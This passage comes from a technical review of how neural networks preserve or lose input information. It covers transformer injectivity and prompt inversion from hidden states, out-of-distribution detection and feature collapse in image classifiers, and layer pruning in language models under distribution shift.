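These figures are lower bounds on what can be recovered, because more powerful decoders recovered more in layers with a real bottleneck. They also exaggerate the loss for a layer as a whole, because the outputs at neighbouring positions can hold information that a single output lacks. When a layer computes the output at every position from a 3 × 3 patch, each input position belongs to up to nine patches.

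### Image classifiers that discard nothing

A network can classify images well without losing any information before its final step. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon built such a network in *i-RevNet* (2018). Each block splits its input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$y_1 = x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 + F(x_2).$$

To undo the block, one reads $x_2$ from $y_1$, computes $F(x_2)$ again and subtracts it from $y_2$ to recover $x_1$. This works even if $F$ maps different inputs to the same output. For example, if $F$ squares its input, the block maps (3, −2) to (−2, 7), and subtracting (−2)² = 4 from 7 gives back the 3. This classifier shrinks the image grid by moving values into additional channels, whereas other classifiers discard values.

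On ImageNet, the network was about as accurate as comparable ResNets. It discards information only when it reduces the last features to class scores. Even so, Jacobsen and colleagues found that its features contract with depth and the classes become easier to separate linearly.

So good classification doesn't require discarding information, and contraction can produce much of the effect that the bottleneck theory attributes to information loss. The result doesn't show that ordinary classifiers preserve their inputs, since ReLUs and pooling layers can map different inputs to the same features. It also concerns exact reconstruction. If the network shrinks a direction a thousandfold, the information along it is still there, but a little noise would hide it.

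### Why different prompts get different states

For language models there is a general theorem. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a transformer that reads text from left to right almost surely gives every prompt its own last-token state. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random choice of the initial weights. The proof runs as follows:

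1. Choose two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ and treat the model's weights $\theta$ as the variable. Let $h(\theta)$ be the squared distance between the two last-token states. The prompts collide where $h(\theta) = 0$.
2. Every component of the model is a real-analytic function, which means that a convergent power series describes it around each point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. For instance, if two tokens have the one-number embeddings $u$ and $v$, then $(u-v)^2$ is zero only on the line $u = v$, which has no area in the plane of possible pairs.
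3. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out that $h$ is zero everywhere. If the last tokens differ, one can switch off everything except the embeddings. If the prompts first differ earlier, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that place.
4. Random weights from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing on a set without volume. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.
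5. Training could in principle move the weights onto such a set. With the loss $\theta^2/2$ and a step size of 1, gradient descent would send every starting value to exactly 0. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that steps of size below 1 can't flatten a region of weights in this way for a transformer with the usual loss. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

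The theorem sets no lower limit on the dimension of the features. A line can contain any finite number of distinct points, so the last-token states could all differ even if their effective rank were almost 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues checked the result on trained models by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 passages from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other sources. None of the roughly 5 billion pairs of states were identical in any layer of any model. They then took the ten passages with the closest states and added every possible next token to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no identical states.

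| Model | Smallest distance, first layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances between the prompts' vectors grow with depth, but this is weak evidence that the prompts become easier to tell apart. Schulte and Rügamer found that the vectors get longer from layer to layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which would increase the distances anyway.

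### How far the theorem reaches

The proof requires smooth activation functions, such as the GELU that many language models use. The second step fails for a ReLU, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2\theta)$ is zero for every negative $\theta$, which is a set with nonzero volume. The theorem therefore doesn't cover OPT, whose feedforward blocks use ReLUs. Collisions are probably still rare there, because the residual connections carry a copy of each token's vector past the ReLUs.

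Nikolaou and colleagues prove the result for plain gradient descent, on all the data or on batches. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that also rescales each step using past gradients. The theorem as stated doesn't rule out exact collisions under Adam, though they would be surprising.

Rounding is a more serious limit, because the theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. If each uses 16 bits, the state has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. Some of these prompts must therefore produce the same state, whatever the model's weights. Nearly all of them are strings of random tokens, however, and ordinary text carries far fewer bits per token.

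For realistic prompts, rounding seems to cause no collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, but the states kept a higher precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) rounded the states themselves to 8 bits in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, and found no exact collisions in any layer among the last-token states of large sets of prompts.

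Distinct states can still be too close together to be useful. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the states of the closest pair of prompts were 0.001 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 along the line between them would make them almost impossible to tell apart. Injectivity is enough to answer the first of the four questions, but it helps little with the second.

### Rebuilding a prompt from the states at every position

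Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the exact prompt from the model's weights and the states of one layer at all positions. It relies on each state depending only on its own token and the ones before it. SipIt first searches for the token that reproduces the state at position 1. It then keeps that token fixed, searches for the second token in the same way, and continues to the end of the prompt.

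For a prompt of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, this takes at most a million trials, whereas trying every whole prompt would take about $10^{94}$. SipIt also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. It also recovered every token of 50 shorter prompts in versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

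SipIt still recovers the right token if the errors in the states are less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. This condition is much easier to meet than it would be for whole prompts, because each state only has to distinguish one token from the rest of the vocabulary, which takes about 16 bits in GPT-2. SipIt's success therefore shows that each state identifies its own token once the earlier ones are known, but not that the whole text can be extracted from one state.

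*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a slower method on GPT-2 Small, again with the states at every position. For each position, the method adjusts an artificial token vector until the model's state matches the target. It then looks for real tokens near that vector and tests them one by one.

| Method | Prompts | Fully recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates | 450 | 66.9% |
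| Up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates | 200 | 97.5% |
| SipIt | 100 | 100% |

All the prompts were ten tokens long and came from web pages. On the 100 prompts used for SipIt, the other two settings recovered 73% and 96%. SipIt was also at least 27 times as fast.

SipIt succeeded on the same states, so the failures came from the search rather than from missing information. Most of the failures involved common words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose vectors lie close to those of many other tokens. Rare words and names were easier to recover. The 97.5% is also partly due to brute force, because 10,000 candidates are about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary.

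### Rebuilding a text from its last state alone

Most measurements of dimension across texts use only the last token's state, so recovering the input from that single vector is the more relevant case for them. The theorem implies that the exact state determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state alone to future work.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several language models and trained a second network to rebuild each text from the last layer's state at the last token. The table shows the share of tokens that the second network identified correctly.

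| Length of the text in tokens | BERT-large | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40.2% | 34.8% | 35.7% |
| 64 | 11.6% | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 256 | 6.6% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 512 | 6.0% | 5.3% | 5.6% |

For texts of 512 tokens, this is hardly better than the 4.7% that Badger obtained from a small transformer with random weights. More predictable texts were easier, and the share for BERT-large rose to 72.3% for 16-token passages about mathematics.

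A single vector is large enough to store most of a short passage. When Badger trained a small transformer specifically to store texts, 95.4% of the tokens in 256-token passages could be recovered from one vector of 512 numbers. Badger argues that training on next-token prediction does little to make a model keep most earlier tokens in an accessible form, because the prediction usually requires only a few of them.

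These results are consistent with the theorem. Badger limited the training of each decoder to about 24 hours on one H100 data-centre chip, and a better decoder might recover more. But the results show that injectivity guarantees little in practice. A cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, gives practically every file a different code, yet nobody can recover a file's contents from its code.

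Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information can't be the reason a probe or an inversion method fails, but this is true only of exact states. If a model has shrunk its representation of a property until rounding or noise hides it, the information is missing in practice. If the property is still strongly represented but arranged along a curve, a linear probe can fail where a nonlinear one would succeed.

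## The view that collapse strips unusual inputs of their information

Training a classifier favors features that separate its own classes, whether or not they preserve the details of images from other sources. A network could therefore keep nearly everything useful about ordinary images while losing most of what an unusual image contains. Uematsu, Haruki and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dimensionality-induced information loss of outliers in deep neural networks* that image classifiers do this, and that most of the loss happens around the layer where the dimension of the features drops.

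### How a low-rank layer filters its inputs

The argument starts from low-rank weight matrices, which weight decay and depth both favour. Such a matrix passes on only a few directions, and training aligns these with the features of ordinary inputs. The features of an unusual input point in other directions, so most of their length lies in the matrix's null space and is not passed on.

Suppose a layer receives four numbers and its weights keep only the first two:

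$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The ordinary input (3, 2, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (3, 2) and keeps 99.9% of its length. The unusual input (0.2, 0.1, 3, 2) is about as long, but it becomes (0.2, 0.1) and keeps 6% of its length.

Uematsu and colleagues think that the remainder is mainly the average trait of the input's dataset, which they call dataset bias. If every image in a collection shows a digit, their features share an offset from zero, and some of that offset remains after the weights are applied. For example, a second digit might have the features (0.2, 0.12, −2, 4). The two digits are 5.4 apart before the layer and 0.02 apart after it, but both are still more than 0.2 from zero, so the layer has removed almost all of the difference between them while preserving what they share.

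A reader could fairly object that the numbers in any such example were chosen to produce the result. A null space removes directions, and nothing inherent to it makes those directions more likely to carry individual differences than shared traits. ReLUs can also produce a shared offset in any dataset, because their outputs are never negative. This part of the account therefore needs separate evidence.

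### The drop at one layer

Uematsu and colleagues trained two VGGs and two ResNets on CIFAR-10, each from ten random starting points. Their unusual inputs came from CIFAR-100, whose small photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10, and from SVHN (photographed house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

In the early layers, the stable ranks of the weights and of the feature covariance both rose steeply as the number of channels grew. Both then fell sharply at nearly the same depth, which Uematsu and colleagues call the transition layer. They chose this layer by hand and then looked for changes in other measurements near it, which makes it easier to see agreement in noisy curves. The transition layer usually comes just after the last pooling layer inside the network, so pooling could contribute to some of the changes there.

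They next tested how well each layer's features reveal unusual images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features $h$ are from the nearest class mean $\mu_c$, relative to the usual spread $\Sigma$ within classes:

$$M(h) = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}.$$

If ordinary features have a standard deviation of 3 along one direction and 0.1 along another, a deviation of 1 counts as 0.33 standard deviations along the first and 10 along the second. The usual measure of such a detector's performance is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unusual image as more unusual than a random ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

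In early layers, the AUROC varied a lot with the layer and the dataset, but after the transition layer it stayed high for all three collections of unusual images. Uematsu and colleagues conclude that the features of unusual images lie along directions in which the features of ordinary images barely vary.

This links dimension to detection, but it doesn't measure lost information. When the features of ordinary images vary less along a direction, the Mahalanobis distance magnifies any remaining deviation in that direction. Detection can therefore improve even if unusual images keep all their detail.

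The pattern also depends on the number of classes. Networks trained on SVHN or MNIST, which also have ten classes, behaved much like those trained on CIFAR-10. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the weights did not become low-dimensional in the same way, detection varied from layer to layer throughout the network, and the other signs of a transition mostly disappeared. Uematsu and colleagues suspect their networks were too small for 100 classes. Until someone finds the transition in a larger network trained on many classes, the account is best supported for small classification tasks.

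### Layer similarity and noise

To compare two layers, Uematsu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each layer, they computed the inner products between the centred features of every pair of 10,000 images, which gives a matrix $K$. The similarity of the two layers is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K_1,K_2) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1^\top K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F}.$$

The similarity measure equals 1 if two layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. The layers after the transition all had similar arrangements, for both ordinary and unusual images. The arrangement of ordinary images changed gradually across the transition, while that of CIFAR-100 images changed abruptly.

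The example layer would have this effect. Ordinary inputs differ mostly in the two coordinates that the layer keeps, so their arrangement is mostly preserved, while unusual inputs differ mostly in the last two, which it deletes. But CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so it would change almost as much if the layer shrank the last two coordinates a thousandfold instead of deleting them. The result shows that the arrangement changes, but not whether a later layer could restore it.

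For the noise test, they added random noise $\eta$ at one layer, scaled to a tenth of the length of the features, and measured the relative change at a later layer:

$$\psi = \frac{\|f(h+\eta\|h\|)-f(h)\|^2}{\|f(h)\|^2},$$

where $f$ is the part of the network between the two layers. When they added the noise before the transition and measured after it, unusual images were much more sensitive than ordinary ones. When both layers were on the same side, there was little difference.

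In the four-number example, half of the noise's squared length gets through on average, whichever input it is added to. That gives $\psi = 0.005$ for the ordinary input and 1.3 for the unusual one. The unusual input's remaining signal is weaker than the noise, so with noise present, it has lost most of its information in the practical sense.

This test is probably the most relevant, but it isn't independent of the others. Uematsu and colleagues point out that the average sensitivity of a linear layer is proportional to $\|W\|_F^2\|h\|^2/\|Wh\|^2$. Sensitivity is therefore another measure of how much of the input's length the weights keep.

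### Lopsided predictions

If only a shared trait remains, the network should assign most images of an unusual dataset to the same few classes. Uematsu and colleagues measured how unevenly the images were spread across the ten classes with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the classes' shares divided by the average share. It is 0 if every class gets a tenth of the images and 3 if one class gets them all.

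For ten classes, a coefficient of variation of $v$ corresponds to spreading the images evenly over $10/(1+v^2)$ classes. This number is the participation ratio of the classes' shares of the images. The ranges below cover the four networks.

| Images | Coefficient of variation | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.50–0.52 | 7.9–8.0 |
| SVHN | 1.32–1.45 | 3.2–3.6 |
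| MNIST | 1.40–1.58 | 2.9–3.4 |

The digits end up in few classes, as the account predicts, but a network that lost no information could produce the same result. Handwritten digits are all pale strokes on a dark background, and a classifier that has to label each one as an animal or a vehicle might reasonably keep choosing the same class. The milder imbalance for CIFAR-100 fits either explanation, since its images are more varied.

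### Detecting unusual inputs by alignment

The account suggests a simple detector, which measures what share of a feature vector's length lies along the directions that the next weight matrix keeps. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a method of this kind, NuSA. Uematsu and colleagues changed it by first discarding every direction whose singular value is below about 1% of the largest. If $V_\epsilon$ contains the directions that remain, the score is

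$$s(h) = \frac{\|V_\epsilon^\top h\|}{\|h\|}.$$

The cut-off matters because trained weights rarely have singular values of exactly zero. If the example's matrix instead multiplied the last two coordinates by 0.001, it would have full rank, so both inputs would score 100% without a cut-off. With the cut-off, they would again score 99.9% and 6%.

The paper's main text classifies inputs with large scores as unusual, but the procedure in its appendix classifies those with small scores as unusual. The appendix must be right, because ordinary features line up with the weights and so have large scores, as in the example. The original NuSA method likewise flags inputs with a large part in the null space, and therefore a small part in the directions the weights keep. Using the main text's rule instead would turn an AUROC of 0.901 into 0.099.

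These are the AUROCs for VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.886 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.948 | 0.936 |
| NuSA without the cut-off | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Alignment with the cut-off | 0.901 | 0.960 | 0.978 |

The new score improves on NuSA by a large margin, which is good evidence that the weak directions of the weights are mostly unhelpful here. Its advantage over the Mahalanobis distance is tiny for CIFAR-100 and clearer for the digits. The new score was best or tied for best in eleven of twelve combinations of network, training set and unusual set.

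A detector only has to classify an image as usual or unusual, which takes a single bit, so it can succeed whether or not the features still show what the image contains. None of these experiments tested whether unusual images could be reconstructed from their features, or whether those features reveal other properties of the images, so the loss of information remains an inference.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

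Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe a similar filter but a different remainder. They find that as inputs become stranger, a network's predictions often approach the best guess it could make without seeing the input at all:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}(f,y_i),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and $y_i$ are the training labels. With the usual loss for classifiers, this guess gives each class its frequency in the training data, or 10% for each class of CIFAR-10. With squared error, it is the average label.

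Kang and colleagues tested image networks and a small language model on eight datasets. The unusual inputs included blurred faces, sketches of objects the network had been trained to recognize in photographs, and skin images from another country. To measure how unusual a set of inputs was, they trained a separate classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's predictions usually came to the best constant prediction.

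The result for text is weaker than the rest. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues excluded the reviews by new users that the network had classified correctly. Networks tend to be less certain about their mistakes even without a shift, so this selection alone brings the predictions closer to the constant.

Kang and colleagues tested whether unusual inputs simply make all outputs smaller, using networks that predict both a value and its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty grew as inputs became more unusual, as expected if the network is approaching its best constant guess.

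### Why the constant takes over

Kang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a small digit network and a ResNet-20, using rotated digits and noisy pictures. In the later layers, the product of the weights and the features shrank as the inputs became more unusual. A smaller share of the features' length also lay along the main directions of the weights, the same misalignment that Uematsu and colleagues describe.

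The biases do not shrink with the input, so they make up more and more of the result. With a bias of (0.5, 0.5), the example layer gives (3.5, 2.5) for the ordinary input and (0.7, 0.6) for the unusual one. The bias is a small part of the first result but most of the second.

To see what the biases produce alone, Kang and colleagues set the signal entering a late layer to zero and ran the remaining layers. The output was close to the best constant guess. This is good evidence for the mechanism because it tests the biases' contribution directly. They saw the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

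They also offer a theorem for deep ReLU networks that have two classes and no biases. With enough depth and width, training favours weight matrices that are nearly rank 1. If the features of unusual inputs miss the one important direction at any layer, the final output is supposed to be small. The stated bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)| \lesssim C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\tfrac{L+1}{L}}\right),$$

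where $\epsilon$ limits the part of the features along that direction, $L$ is the number of layers, and $C_0$ limits how much the whole network can stretch an input.

This bound doesn't establish the conclusion. Its second term approaches 1 as depth grows, so the bound stays near $C_0$ even when $\epsilon$ is zero, and no input of length 1 or less could produce an output above $C_0$ anyway. The term would have shrunk with depth if the proof hadn't dropped a −1 under a square root. The experiments support the mechanism much better than the theorem does.

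The drift can be useful if the best constant guess is also a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer about a CIFAR-10 picture, with 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the picture is ignored, naming any class has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so abstaining is best. As they added noise to the pictures, the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, which has no option to abstain, kept naming classes.

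### A shared trait or a constant

In both accounts, unusual features fit the weights poorly and lose much of their length. According to Uematsu and colleagues, what remains depends mainly on the dataset the inputs came from. According to Kang and colleagues, it comes mainly from the network's constants and is therefore similar for every unusual dataset.

The lopsided predictions don't rule out the second view, even though the best constant for CIFAR-10 gives all ten classes the same probability, because the coefficient of variation counts only the top class for each image. Suppose a faint trait shared by all the images raises one class's score to 0.2 while the other nine stay at 0. After the usual conversion to probabilities, that class gets 12% and each of the others 9.8%. Every image is then assigned to the same class, although each prediction is almost identical to the best constant.

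The accounts do conflict over confidence. Uematsu and colleagues suggest that attention to dataset bias could explain why networks are overconfident about unusual inputs, whereas a drift to the constant makes networks less confident. The detection table supports Kang and colleagues on this point. VGG-13's highest class probability alone gave an AUROC of 0.944 on SVHN, which means that a random house number received a lower top probability than a random CIFAR-10 picture about 94% of the time. Some house numbers can still get very confident predictions.

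### Unusual inputs that do not fade

Unusual inputs don't always produce shorter feature vectors. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to fool a classifier, the altered digits produced longer feature vectors than normal digits at every layer, and the predictions moved away from the best constant prediction. This is probably because the alterations push the features towards the directions that the weights respond to most.

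A network that estimates age from faces was another exception. Blurring the faces shortened the features in one of its layers, but adding random bright and dark pixels lengthened the features and raised the network's age estimates. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treated the rough texture as wrinkles. If so, a change's effect on feature length depends on whether it resembles something the network learned to detect, which the overall strangeness of the input doesn't reliably indicate.

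A poorly aligned input can still produce a large output if it is long enough. If the unusual input in the example were 100 times as long, the layer would still keep only 6% of it, but the result would be (20, 10), far longer than the ordinary (3, 2). *Exactness at Inference* (2026) finds that regression networks diverge in this way when they have no normalisation and no limit on their outputs. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and far from the training data it extends the last one. The paper considers the drift to a constant more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible average is less likely to raise suspicion than a huge value.

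### An experiment that removes directions

Most of the evidence so far is correlational. Dimension, alignment and detection change together, but nobody in these studies changed only the rank of the weights to see whether unusual inputs then kept more information.

In *Don't forget the nullspace!*, Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) intervened on the features of classifiers tested on familiar classes in a new setting, such as rotated digits or artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. The new images' features lay partly in directions that the training data's features did not use. When the researchers kept only the directions that gave the best training accuracy, the classifiers consistently did better on the new images.

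This supports the idea that poor alignment causes errors, but suggests that the errors don't come from lost information. If later layers discarded the extra directions completely, removing them would change nothing. Removing them helped, so they were still reaching the output and interfering with it.

### Feature collapse

A network can also make the opposite error and map unusual inputs to the same place as ordinary ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) call this **feature collapse** in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. The example layer can cause it too, because it maps both the unusual input (3, 2, 50, 50) and the ordinary input (3, 2, 0, 0) to (3, 2), so no later layer can distinguish them.

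Fading can turn into feature collapse if a later step rescales vectors to a common length. In the example, the ordinary and unusual vectors are 84° apart before the layer and 7° apart after it, where they differ mainly in length. Rescaling the faded vector (0.2, 0.1) to the length of the ordinary vector (3, 2) gives about (3.2, 1.6), which is close to the ordinary vector.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues studied networks whose last step is a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain as features move away from the training data. This uncertainty identifies unusual inputs only if their features are far from those of the training data. They found that the training objective encourages collapse because it contains the penalty $\log|K+\sigma^2 I|$, where $K$ holds the similarities between training points and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For two points with similarity $k$ and $\sigma^2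 = 0.01$, the determinant is $1.0201-k^2$. It falls from 1.02 to 0.02 as $k$ rises from 0 to 1, so merging the points lowers the penalty.

Their remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances:

$$L_1\,d(x_1,x_2) \le \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\| \le L_2\,d(x_1,x_2).$$

The lower limit prevents different inputs from merging, and the upper one keeps similar inputs together. In practice, the method combines residual connections with spectral normalisation, which limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix. In telling SVHN from CIFAR-10, one version of the method had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it, and a second version had 0.876 without it and 0.958 with it.

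These comparisons overstate the constraint's effect because they compare unconstrained VGG-19s with constrained wide ResNets. Plain networks don't always collapse. Uematsu and colleagues' VGG-13 had no such constraint and reached 0.948 on the same task with the Mahalanobis distance. The Gaussian process objective probably explains much of the difference.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the reduction in collapse to residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it did not prevent collapse, and some features irrelevant to the classes still disappeared.

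*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) says that feature collapse makes it impossible to detect unusual inputs from high-level features. This is true of unusual inputs whose features exactly match those of ordinary ones, but whole datasets rarely seem to collapse so completely. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives a simple check, which is to estimate how common each feature vector would be among ordinary inputs. If the values for ordinary and unusual inputs don't overlap, no unusual input can have the same features as an ordinary one. An overlap doesn't prove collapse, because two different vectors can be equally common.

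It is also unclear whether neural collapse, the shrinking of each class to a point, makes unusual inputs harder to detect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Haas and colleagues as evidence that features close to neural collapse separate unusual inputs less well. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) cites the same study for the claim that a form of regularisation speeds up neural collapse and makes unusual inputs easier to separate. Tight classes leave more empty space in which the features of unusual inputs could stand out, but they also mean the network ignores more of each input. Which effect is stronger may well depend on the inputs.

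### Information that the classifier ignores

The final features of a large classifier still contain a lot of information about unusual images, in directions that hardly affect its answer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the final weight matrix turns 2,048 features into 1,000 class scores, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on the scores. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) split the features into a part that strongly affects the scores and a part that barely does. They then compared each image with training images using each part alone and both together. The table gives the average AUROC.

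| Features compared | Images similar to ImageNet | Images far from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Part that strongly affects the scores | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| All features | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Part that barely affects the scores | 0.675 | 0.927 |

For images far from ImageNet, the nearly ignored part works best by a wide margin. Zöngür and colleagues explain that training hardly shapes the directions in this part, so they behave like the features of a random network and still reflect general properties of the input. These directions are the least useful for images that resemble ImageNet.

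So in this network, far-off images still have some distinctive information when they reach the last matrix. This limits how far one can extend Uematsu and colleagues' account, but doesn't refute it, because they expect less compression with many classes. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) likewise argues that signs of an unusual input often survive in weak directions, where common detectors miss them because the main directions have much larger variance.

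### Detection from earlier layers

If late layers discard what makes an input unusual, unusual inputs should be easier to detect from an earlier layer. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, choose such a layer without retraining the network. They consider only layers where differences within classes still make up more than 20% of the variance, and pick the one where assigning each image to the nearest class mean is most accurate. They then fit a new probabilistic model to that layer's features. With this addition, a VGG-16 matched a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation.

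Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, report a less encouraging result for single layers. They tested seven kinds of pretrained image model, using ImageNet as the ordinary data and photographs of wildlife, scenes and textures as the unusual data. Most models detected unusual images best at or near the final layer. A few middle layers did better, but the gains were small and depended on the model.

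Combining layers worked better, at least for CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. Meza De la Jara and colleagues averaged the confidence scores of several layers, always including the last, and the largest gains came from combining three to six. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the share of unusual images that passed as ordinary fell from 42% to 31% on average for one CLIP model. Results varied widely, with the share falling from 57% to 26% for textures but rising from 37% to 46% for one collection of scenes. Transformers trained on labelled images hardly benefited.

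Jimenez and Katzfuss fit a new model to the chosen middle-layer features, while Meza De la Jara and colleagues reuse the output step that the network learned for its last layer. That step may not suit middle-layer features, so its poor results there are weak evidence that the middle layers lack the information.

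## Whether language models fade or amplify unusual inputs

In image classifiers, the feature vectors of unusual inputs often get shorter from layer to layer. *TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite in transformers, where token vectors can spread further apart for unusual prompts than for familiar ones, and removing some of the layers then improves the model's answers.

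### Larger and smaller coefficients

Sharma and colleagues began with a task whose training inputs they controlled, because it is hard to know which texts are unusual for a language model trained on much of the web. Each prompt lists points on a line $y = ax + b$ and ends with a new $x$, and the network has to predict $y$. They trained a 12-layer transformer on lines with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1, then tested it on wider ranges.

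The mean squared error was 0.000008 on the training range and 0.041 on coefficients from −2 to 2, where always answering zero would give 1.78. Sharma and colleagues then applied TALE, a method that repeatedly removes the whole layer whose absence most improves results on validation examples from the target task, and stops when no removal helps.

Removing layers never lowered the error on the training range. On the range from −2 to 2, it lowered the error by 15%, to 0.034, but the pruned network's error on the training range was about 1,500 times the full network's. On coefficients from −10 to 10, removing four layers lowered the error by only 7%, to 28.6, compared with an error of 44.4 for always answering zero. The removed layers therefore cause only a small part of the failure on distant inputs.

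Sharma and colleagues measured how far the last token's vector lies from those of the earlier tokens inside the network. When the coefficients were between 1 and 2, these distances grew through the layers to about 385, well above the level for familiar inputs, and pruning reduced them. They then reversed the shift, training on coefficients from 1 to 2 and testing on −1 to 1. The distances did not inflate, and pruning increased them towards the familiar level. Sharma and colleagues conclude that pruning corrects a mismatch with familiar inputs in either direction, rather than simply shrinking vectors.

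The reversed experiment also suggests a simpler reason for the inflation, which is that the prompt contains larger numbers. The root-mean-square value of $y$ is about 2.6 times as large for coefficients between 1 and 2 as for coefficients between −1 and 1. In both experiments the larger numbers went with the larger distances, whichever range the network had trained on, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't predict whether distances grow or shrink.

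### Removing layers from a fine-tuned Llama

Sharma and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with worked solutions. They treated MATH500, a set of 500 problems, as the familiar task.

| Test | All layers | After TALE |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (familiar) | 87.5% | 87.5%, no removal helped |
| MMLU mathematics questions (shifted) | 36.7% | 44.1% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage (shifted) | 83.7% | 86.7% |

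In the paper's text, the rise from 36.7% to 44.1% is for the whole of MMLU, but in its results table it is for the mathematics questions. The table is probably right, because a separate test on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions gave almost the same starting accuracy, 36.0%. If so, the shifted task is also mathematics and may differ mostly in format, with multiple-choice questions instead of worked solutions.

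The familiar task is a poor comparison too. The fine-tuning data included the MATH500 problems, repeated ten times, so the 87.5% partly reflects memorised answers. TALE also selects layers by their effect on the target task, which slightly adapts the model to that task. A model fitted closely to one task and not to another could show the same asymmetry even if unusual inputs caused no distortion.

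As expected, the distances between tokens were larger for MMLU prompts than for MATH500 prompts from about layer 14 onwards. Removing five layers brought them closer together.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues kept every layer but scaled down what one of the removable layers adds to the running sum:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \alpha\,\Delta_\ell(h_\ell).$$

| $\alpha$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
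|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the shifted task | 36.7% | 37.4% | 37.0% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 38.9% |

The paper calls the improvement monotone, although accuracy dips at 0.6. The trend suggests that the size of the layer's contribution matters, not only whether the layer is present. But this is a small effect in a single layer, and the sweep doesn't include the familiar task.

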